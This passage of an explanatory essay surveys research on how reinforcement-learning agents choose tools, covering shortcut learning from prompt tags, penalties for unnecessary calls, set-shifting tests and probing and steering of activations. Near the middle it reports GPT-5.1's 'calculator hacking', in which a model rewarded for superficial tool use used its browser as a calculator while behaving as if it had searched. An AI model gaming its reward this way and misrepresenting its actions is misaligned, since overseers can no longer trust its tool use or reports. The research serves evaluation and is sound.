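Yang and colleagues think competence explains the difference. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45 and 50 percent. An agent that has not learned to use Python well has no strong habit for a tag to trigger. But search and Python differ in other ways, and the programming tags might have been weaker cues.

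To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped the tags. When programming tags accompanied the factual questions, a task the agent had learned, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. When search-related tags accompanied the maths problems, needless Python calls rose by at most 2.2 points. A large effect therefore appeared only when the agent had learned the task and the tag also suggested the right tool. The evidence that competence matters still comes from one tool that the agent learned to use and one that it did not. Training the agent for longer, until it got better at maths with Python, would test this more directly.

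The strength of the association also mattered. In another set of runs, the researchers varied the share of tagged training questions that went with search:

| Tagged questions that went with search | Increase on harder maths | Increase on school maths |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 80% | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 70% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
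| 60% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |

The sudden drop below 80 percent may not be a real threshold, because each row comes from a single 30-step training run with one random seed. A second run at 70 or 80 percent could have given the opposite result, and with longer training the model might also learn weaker associations. The same limits apply to all the experiments in the paper, so the 39-point increase shows that the shortcut can form but doesn't show how often it would.

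### How right answers hide a needless search

A needless search often does no harm to the answer, because the agent can ignore what it finds. Yang and colleagues express this by splitting the chance of a correct answer according to the tool T that the agent chooses:

P(correct) = Σ P(T) × P(correct | T)

On school maths, the web-index label raised the search rate from 0.9 to 40.1 percent, but accuracy only went from 84.4 to 83.0 percent, as expected if searching first makes little difference to whether the agent solves a problem. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed the shortcut, and a reward that depends only on answers does not detect it either.

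Accuracy on school maths fell from 93.4 to 81.6 percent with the answer-format instruction, a loss of 11.8 points. The search rate rose by only 9.5 points, so the extra searches could not explain the whole loss even if every one had led to a wrong answer. The instruction must also have interfered with the agent's work in some other way. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to tool use in both directions, and a tool test should record the calls themselves.

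Yang and colleagues' remedy is to reward the choice of tool directly. During training, another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one:

total reward = reward for the answer − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

With this penalty, the agent searched on at most 0.3 percent of maths problems, with or without a tag, and its maths accuracy did not fall. An agent that had stopped searching altogether would get the same result, so one would also have to check that the agent still searches when a factual question requires it. The judge also had instructions to assess whether the question needed the tool, which is what the maths test measures, so the penalty depends on someone knowing in advance what a good choice looks like.

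### From mathematics to other subjects

The experiments above changed a tool or a prompt and looked for failures. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept the tool the same and changed the subject matter. The researchers trained models to use a Python interpreter on maths problems only, then tested them on other subjects, including physics, biology, business and philosophy. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

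| Model | Contest maths (AIME 2025) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Applying theorems (TheoremQA) | Mixed subjects (WebInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter, no training | 1.1% | 32.4% | 41.4% | 60.4% |
| Interpreter, no training | 0.6% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| Interpreter, after training on maths | 36.7% | 35.6% | 50.3% | 73.6% |

Training raised scores in every column, and a 32-billion-parameter model improved in the same way. The interpreter had lowered the untrained model's scores, so part of the apparent gain is a recovery of that loss. Compared with the model without an interpreter, the trained model scored 13 points higher on mixed subjects but only 3 points higher on graduate-level science.

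Chen and colleagues conclude that the model learned general strategies for using tools. But practice at maths might also have improved its reasoning, with or without an interpreter. The same trend in philosophy, where running code seldom helps much, suggests a more general improvement. Two comparisons would help distinguish these explanations: a model trained on the same maths problems without an interpreter, and the trained model with its interpreter switched off.

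They also credit their training format, which includes a standard way to submit answers and a separate reward for correct formatting. Removing any one part of the format lowered scores by 9 to 13 points on mixed subjects and by about as much on contest maths, so the format seems to help the model learn in general, with no special benefit for transfer.

The interpreter's name, description and function never changed, so the experiment tests whether a model can find new uses for a familiar tool. A model could do this while recognising the interpreter only by its name.

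### Do larger models show the same effects?

Lv et al. and Yang et al. both used a 7-billion-parameter model. Repeating their experiments on the largest models would require control over their training, which few people outside the companies that build them have. Outsiders can still change the tools and observe what a trained model does.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a classic psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. The agent handles a series of scheduling requests and has three groups of tools that do the same job. The groups differ only in their names, neutrally worded descriptions and hidden reliability. At any time only one group works, and calls to the others return a failure.

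Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Each session then continues in three separate versions: B keeps working, A starts working again, or C works for the first time. The table gives the share of requests after the 40th that each model completed, averaged over 16 sessions.

| Model | B goes on working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
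| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when C became the group that worked. Avoiding C made sense at first, because it had failed whenever they tried it. But the new phase lasted 25 requests, and a model that tried another group after each failure would have found C after at most two failed calls. At least 93 percent of its calls (25 of 27) would then have gone to C. The four models sent between 17 and 40 percent of their calls there.

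A low share of calls to C can result from different behaviours. GPT-5.5 sent only 25 percent of its calls to C but completed 87 percent of requests, because it often called several groups at once, which is wasteful but protects against breakdowns. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did not call C at all, and its requests failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to choose one group early and stay with it, so some of its sessions went very well and others very badly.

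Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure. The overall score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but hardly improved the other two models' scores. GPT-5.5 could evidently follow the evidence from its failed calls but did not do so by default.

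The wording of the tool descriptions also had a large effect. In a cloud-storage task with five groups of tools, GPT-5.5 called all five groups per request when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, and about one when they presented them as rival providers. Neither wording indicated which group worked. Ye suggests that more capable models tend to keep using the working group, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.5.

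These tests do not show whether reinforcement learning taught a large model to call a tool for the wrong reason, but one incident suggests that it can. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a training bug had led to what it called "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1. The bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool, so the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to call a tool that the task did not need, but here the reward itself favoured the needless calls and no irrelevant tag was involved.

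Larger models seem to share some of these weaknesses. They can persist with a tool that has stopped working, and a false description or a change of wording can mislead them. We don't know whether they learn shortcuts as easily as the 7-billion-parameter model did when a tag happens to accompany a tool. An experiment like Yang and colleagues' on a much larger model would test this.

### What is new to a model that has read the web?

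An agent in the trap-tube grid had never seen a red cell before training, so the experimenter knew exactly what it had encountered. Language models, however, first train on a large amount of text, including manuals, program code and descriptions of real tools. When researchers call a tool "held-out", they usually mean that it was absent from the last stage of training, but the earlier training text may have described something very similar.

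No agent had seen OpenAgent's synonym `fetch_grownup_price_using_name` in training, but an agent that knew English could ignore every description and still pass by recognising that "grownup price" means the same as "adult cost". Random identifiers are the better test because they prevent this. Even then, the model reads the description with knowledge of English that it did not get from reinforcement learning.

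Training on text can also create shortcuts before any training on tools begins. Lv and colleagues tested a model that had not been trained on their tools. It lost 24 percent of its accuracy when a random identifier replaced a tool's name, and 29 percent when the tool's description prohibited the use that its name suggested. Part of a trained agent's drop in accuracy may therefore come from its earlier training on text.

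In an example from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a user asks for the capital of Brazil. The correct tool is `cou_info.cap`, which the model can identify only from its description, but the model picks `country_info.capital` because that name contains the word "capital". *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that exploits this tendency to match tools by name. The test adds decoys whose names closely resemble those of common tools, such as a currency forecaster next to a tool that gives the current exchange rate.

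*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) measured how often small models chose the right tool when the tools' names were changed but their descriptions were not. Llama3.1-8B chose correctly 58.1 percent of the time with the original names and 31.9 percent with meaningless ones. Oddly, shuffling the original names among the tools, so that they were attached to the wrong descriptions, lowered its score less, to 48.6 percent.

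If the model relied on what names mean, a wrong name should do more harm than a meaningless one. Meaningless names did more harm, which suggests that the model also responds to whether a name looks like the name of a real tool. This is a surface feature, and the model probably learned it from earlier training on text. Results with random identifiers are therefore harder to interpret, since an agent may do badly with `Tool_r6t7` partly because the name looks strange.

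Prior knowledge probably shaped Yang and colleagues' results as well. Search-related tags had a large effect and programming tags a small one, even on the same factual questions, and the most obvious difference between the tags is what their words suggest. The study's design accounts for prior knowledge better than most because it includes the untrained model and a model trained without tags. Subtracting those baselines leaves the effect added by training with the tag. Tests that report only the final agent's score can't be used to separate that effect from prior knowledge.

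A stricter experiment would use tools that no existing document describes, such as two invented operations on pairs of numbers called `dax` and `blick`. Half of the agents would train with `dax` as the first operation and `blick` as the second, and the other half with the names reversed, to cancel out any association the model already has with either word. After training, the experimenter would swap the names in half of the tests and keep the descriptions accurate. An agent that had tied each name to an operation would call the wrong tool after the swap, and one that used the descriptions would not.

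To find out whether an agent can also learn from what a tool does, the experimenter could then give it a false description of the tool and let it try the tool a few times before the test. The agent's first choice in the test would show whether it relied on the description or on the results of its trials.

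## Evidence from inside the trained network

Different policies can behave identically on every test an experimenter runs. In the toy tube, eight rules passed all the tests in the table, but only one was right in every scene. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that walks towards food. The agent may have planned its route, be deciding at each step from memory, or be following a simple heuristic, and its path can look the same in each case.

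Researchers can also examine a trained network's activations, the numbers it computes from its inputs on the way to choosing an action. They can record all of these numbers, change any of them and run the same scene again, which they cannot do with an animal's brain.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small, separate model that predicts a property of the scene from the activations. To look for "the right-hand end is open" in the toy tube, a researcher would record the agent's activations in many scenes, label each scene, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear and compute a weighted sum:

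score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns. A positive score means "open".

An intervention changes h while the agent runs, to see whether its behaviour follows. The researcher can add a multiple of w to push the activations towards "open", copy in activations from another scene, or erase what the probe found:

h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

Suppose the agent's memory holds two numbers. The first, a, is +1 if the right-hand end is green and −1 if it is red. The second, b, is +1 if that end is open and −1 if it is blocked. Training mirrors the tube at random, but the open end is always green, so a and b are always equal. A probe for b can then score 100 percent by reading a. Scenes in which a and b vary independently would prevent this, but even a probe that correctly finds b does not show that the agent uses it. If the agent pushes right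 whenever a is positive, setting b to zero changes nothing, while setting a to zero makes the agent choose at random.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that a probe can recover information a network did not need for its task. The networks were trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one network trained on this data with 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 82.4 percent for a network trained on mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing. Much of the tense information came from word representations learned in earlier training on text. Similarly, a probe that finds a tool's function in a language model may be detecting information the model learned before it used the tool.

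Interventions can mislead too. If the toy agent pushes right whenever a + b is positive, erasing either number alone has no effect in the training scenes, because the other has the same sign. Each test therefore wrongly suggests that the agent doesn't use the erased number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, warns against treating unchanged behaviour as proof that information is unused, since networks often store it in several places. A change in behaviour is better evidence, but a large enough disturbance can change behaviour regardless of what information it affects, so researchers compare the intervention's effect with that of a random change of the same size.

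### A forager's sense of place

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025), also described in a blog post by Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, shows how much probes can reveal without interventions. The paper introduces ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 cells in which an agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it, and every episode takes place in a new arena. It trained with PPO and had a 512-unit memory.

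The researchers borrowed their methods from neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour. They divided the agent's paths into phases and found that it first explored in widening loops, then returned directly to places where it had found food. A statistical model of these returns showed that the agent preferred places it had visited recently and where it had seen more cows and met fewer predators. They also trained linear probes on the agent's memory, much as neuroscientists decode an animal's position from brain recordings. With these probes, they could decode the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

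Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as a sign of planning, but the agent's current position and direction could explain it more simply. An agent that is far north and still heading north will probably be in the north 50 steps later. The researchers compared the probes with a baseline derived from the agent's average movement. A probe given the current position and recent direction would have been a stricter comparison.

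The position code also depended on an extra training objective, which required the agent to predict its own location. Without this objective, the probes did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. This suggests that the position code helps the agent, but removing a training objective can also change other things the network learns. A more direct test would be to alter the stored position in a trained agent and see whether it goes to the wrong place for food.

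### Changing a plan to push a box

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. One bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure.

For each square, the researchers probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer to both. Each probe received only the 32 activations at the matching position in one of the network's three layers. These probes did far better than probes given the raw grid, so the network had already computed much of the prediction. The decoded directions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the predictions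 became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type.

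| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most columns, and their results varied widely. For the agent's own route in layer 3, the standard deviation over five sets was 37.9 points, so at least one set must have worked on more than half of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can send the agent the other way. The most convincing case is the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever produced the right detour.

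This agent therefore represents what its moves will do to another object and acts on that representation, which a fixed sequence of moves would not require. But boxes always looked the same and always moved when pushed, so the experiment does not show whether the agent's predictions depend on a box's appearance or its behavior. An experiment could test this by changing what a push does and letting the agent see the result. If the decoded routes changed to suit the new rule, they would reflect more than appearance. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and another game, but left open whether agents learn to plan in general.

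### Switching a language model's tool

The same methods work on software tools. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's activations over a few requests for each tool. To switch a call from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' averages. In eight models given a list of 15 tools, this produced the chosen tool's name in 56 to 78 percent of the 210 possible switches, compared with at most three for random vectors.

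The averages also predicted which tool a new request needed, but a separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well. The prediction alone could therefore reflect the topic of the request and nothing about the tool.

An intervention that switches the network's call from one tool to another might do so only by raising the score of the second tool's name. This seems to have happened in the last layer. The intervention there could affect only the first word of a name, so it never switched a call between any of the four tools whose names began with "get". In the middle layers, the researchers removed the part of the added vector that favours particular names. At least 92 percent of the switches still occurred where the method had its largest advantage over simply raising a name's score, so the middle layers contain information about the choice beyond the name's first word. It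 is less clear whether this information is about the tool's function, because the vectors worked less well after the researchers renamed the tools.

### Tools grouped by application

In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning organises tools inside a network. They trained the language model Qwen3.5 with GRPO on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, and recorded the activations at the end of each tool call. In a plot of these activations, calls to the same application lay close together even when they did different things. Calls that did the same thing in different applications, such as searching for products on Amazon and for songs on Spotify, lay far apart.

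The researchers defined function by having another model, GPT-5.6-sol, sort AppWorld's 463 ordinary tools into 14 classes, such as deleting an object, listing items or transferring money. Three people checked every label and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Each call contains the application's name and follows a conversation about that application, so some grouping by application is inevitable. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a direction that separates functions. The plot compares two trained agents, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning created the grouping or the model had it before training.

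Their proposed training, also called ToolCompass, adds a second objective to GRPO. It converts the activations for each call into a vector z of length 1 and gives each function class k a typical direction μₖ. The probability that a call belongs to class k is

P(k | z) = exp(μₖ · z / 0.4) / Σⱼ exp(μⱼ · z / 0.4)

Training raises this probability for the correct class and pushes the classes apart. With only two classes, a call with a similarity of 0.8 to its own class and 0.4 to the other would have a probability of 73 percent. Reducing the second similarity to 0 would raise the probability to 88 percent. The changes to the network's weights remain after training, but the agent doesn't use the class directions.

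The researchers excluded two whole applications, Amazon and Gmail, from training, although the tools in both performed familiar kinds of functions. The agent could read the new tools' specifications during the test. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Model and training | Familiar applications | Held-out applications |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, GRPO | 58.3% | 56.8% |
| The same, plus a classifier of functions | 69.1% | 57.3% |
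| The same, plus ToolCompass | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| 9 billion parameters, GRPO | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| The same, plus ToolCompass | 78.2% | 70.0% |

The classifier is the most informative comparison. It used the same labels to train the network to make each call's function easy to identify, but it barely helped with new applications. The network may therefore contain information about function that doesn't help an agent transfer what it has learned. ToolCompass helped with both familiar and new applications. The smaller model gained more on familiar applications than on new ones, so part of the benefit is probably better learning in general.

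In tasks with held-out applications, the smaller model's unproductive calls, as judged by GPT-5.6-sol, also fell from 12.8 to 4.1 per task, while its useful exploratory calls rose from 10.5 to 12.6. With three classes of function held out from FTRL, another collection of tools, a score combining task completion and efficient use of calls rose from 56.7 to 60.4.

Fang and colleagues added a training objective rather than altering the activations of a trained agent. Their results fit the idea that grouping tools by function improves transfer, but the extra objective might help for other reasons. Training another agent with the tools assigned to classes at random would show how much of the benefit depends on grouping them by function.

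### When behaviour and activations disagree

After ordinary GRPO, the 9-billion-parameter agent completed 61 percent of tasks with held-out applications, which is evidence that it can handle new applications even though its activations seemed to group tools by application. It may infer each tool's function from the specification, or represent functions in activations that the plot does not show. The grouping is still a reason to run a harder test, such as putting a tool that searches for songs into an application called Amazon.

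Intervening on the network's activations would justify a stronger conclusion. If altering the activations for colour reversed an agent's choices in the toy tube, but altering those for function did not, the agent would appear to have passed the ordinary tests by relying on colour, a shortcut those tests had failed to detect.

Conversely, an agent can fail even when its activations contain the relevant information. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that probes could recover facts about a task's state that did not always guide the agent's actions. Changing the agent's written reasoning strongly affected which action it preferred, but editing activations that revealed how decided it was did not reliably have that effect. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap in networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Erasing the directions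 that probes had found often did no more harm than erasing random ones, while interventions on the network's whole internal state had much larger effects.

Such an agent has not learned to use the tool relationship, though it may still have some information about the tool. Similarly, some apes could steer food past traps with their fingers but not with a stick. Before drawing this conclusion about the agent, a researcher has to check that the probe has not learned the relationship itself. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels to see how well it performs when there is no real pattern to find. If strengthening the stored information then makes the agent succeed, the information was usable and the agent's training had not connected it to action. If nothing changes, the researcher may have altered the wrong activations.

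The role reversal proposed for the trap-tube grid could combine the two kinds of evidence. In the reversed scenes, green blocks the food and red lets it through, and only the pebbles show the change. The researcher can fit separate probes for colour and function on scenes where the two vary independently, since recording activations does not train the agent. The researcher can then flip the network's representation of each property in the reversed scenes and observe the agent's first push.

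| First push without intervention | Flipping function changes it | Flipping colour changes it | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | No | Function decides the push |
| Wrong | No | Yes | Colour decides the push, even if a probe can find function |
| Right | No | No | The researcher has not found the activations that matter |

An agent that weighs both properties produces the same pattern of results as one that uses only the stronger property. Erasing the stronger property would distinguish them, because an agent that weighs both could still use the weaker one, while an agent that relied only on the stronger one would have to choose at random.

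In the last row, behaviour should outweigh the internal evidence. An agent that scores well above 50 percent on the matched pairs of scenes must be using the pebbles, even if no one can find where the network stores the information from them.
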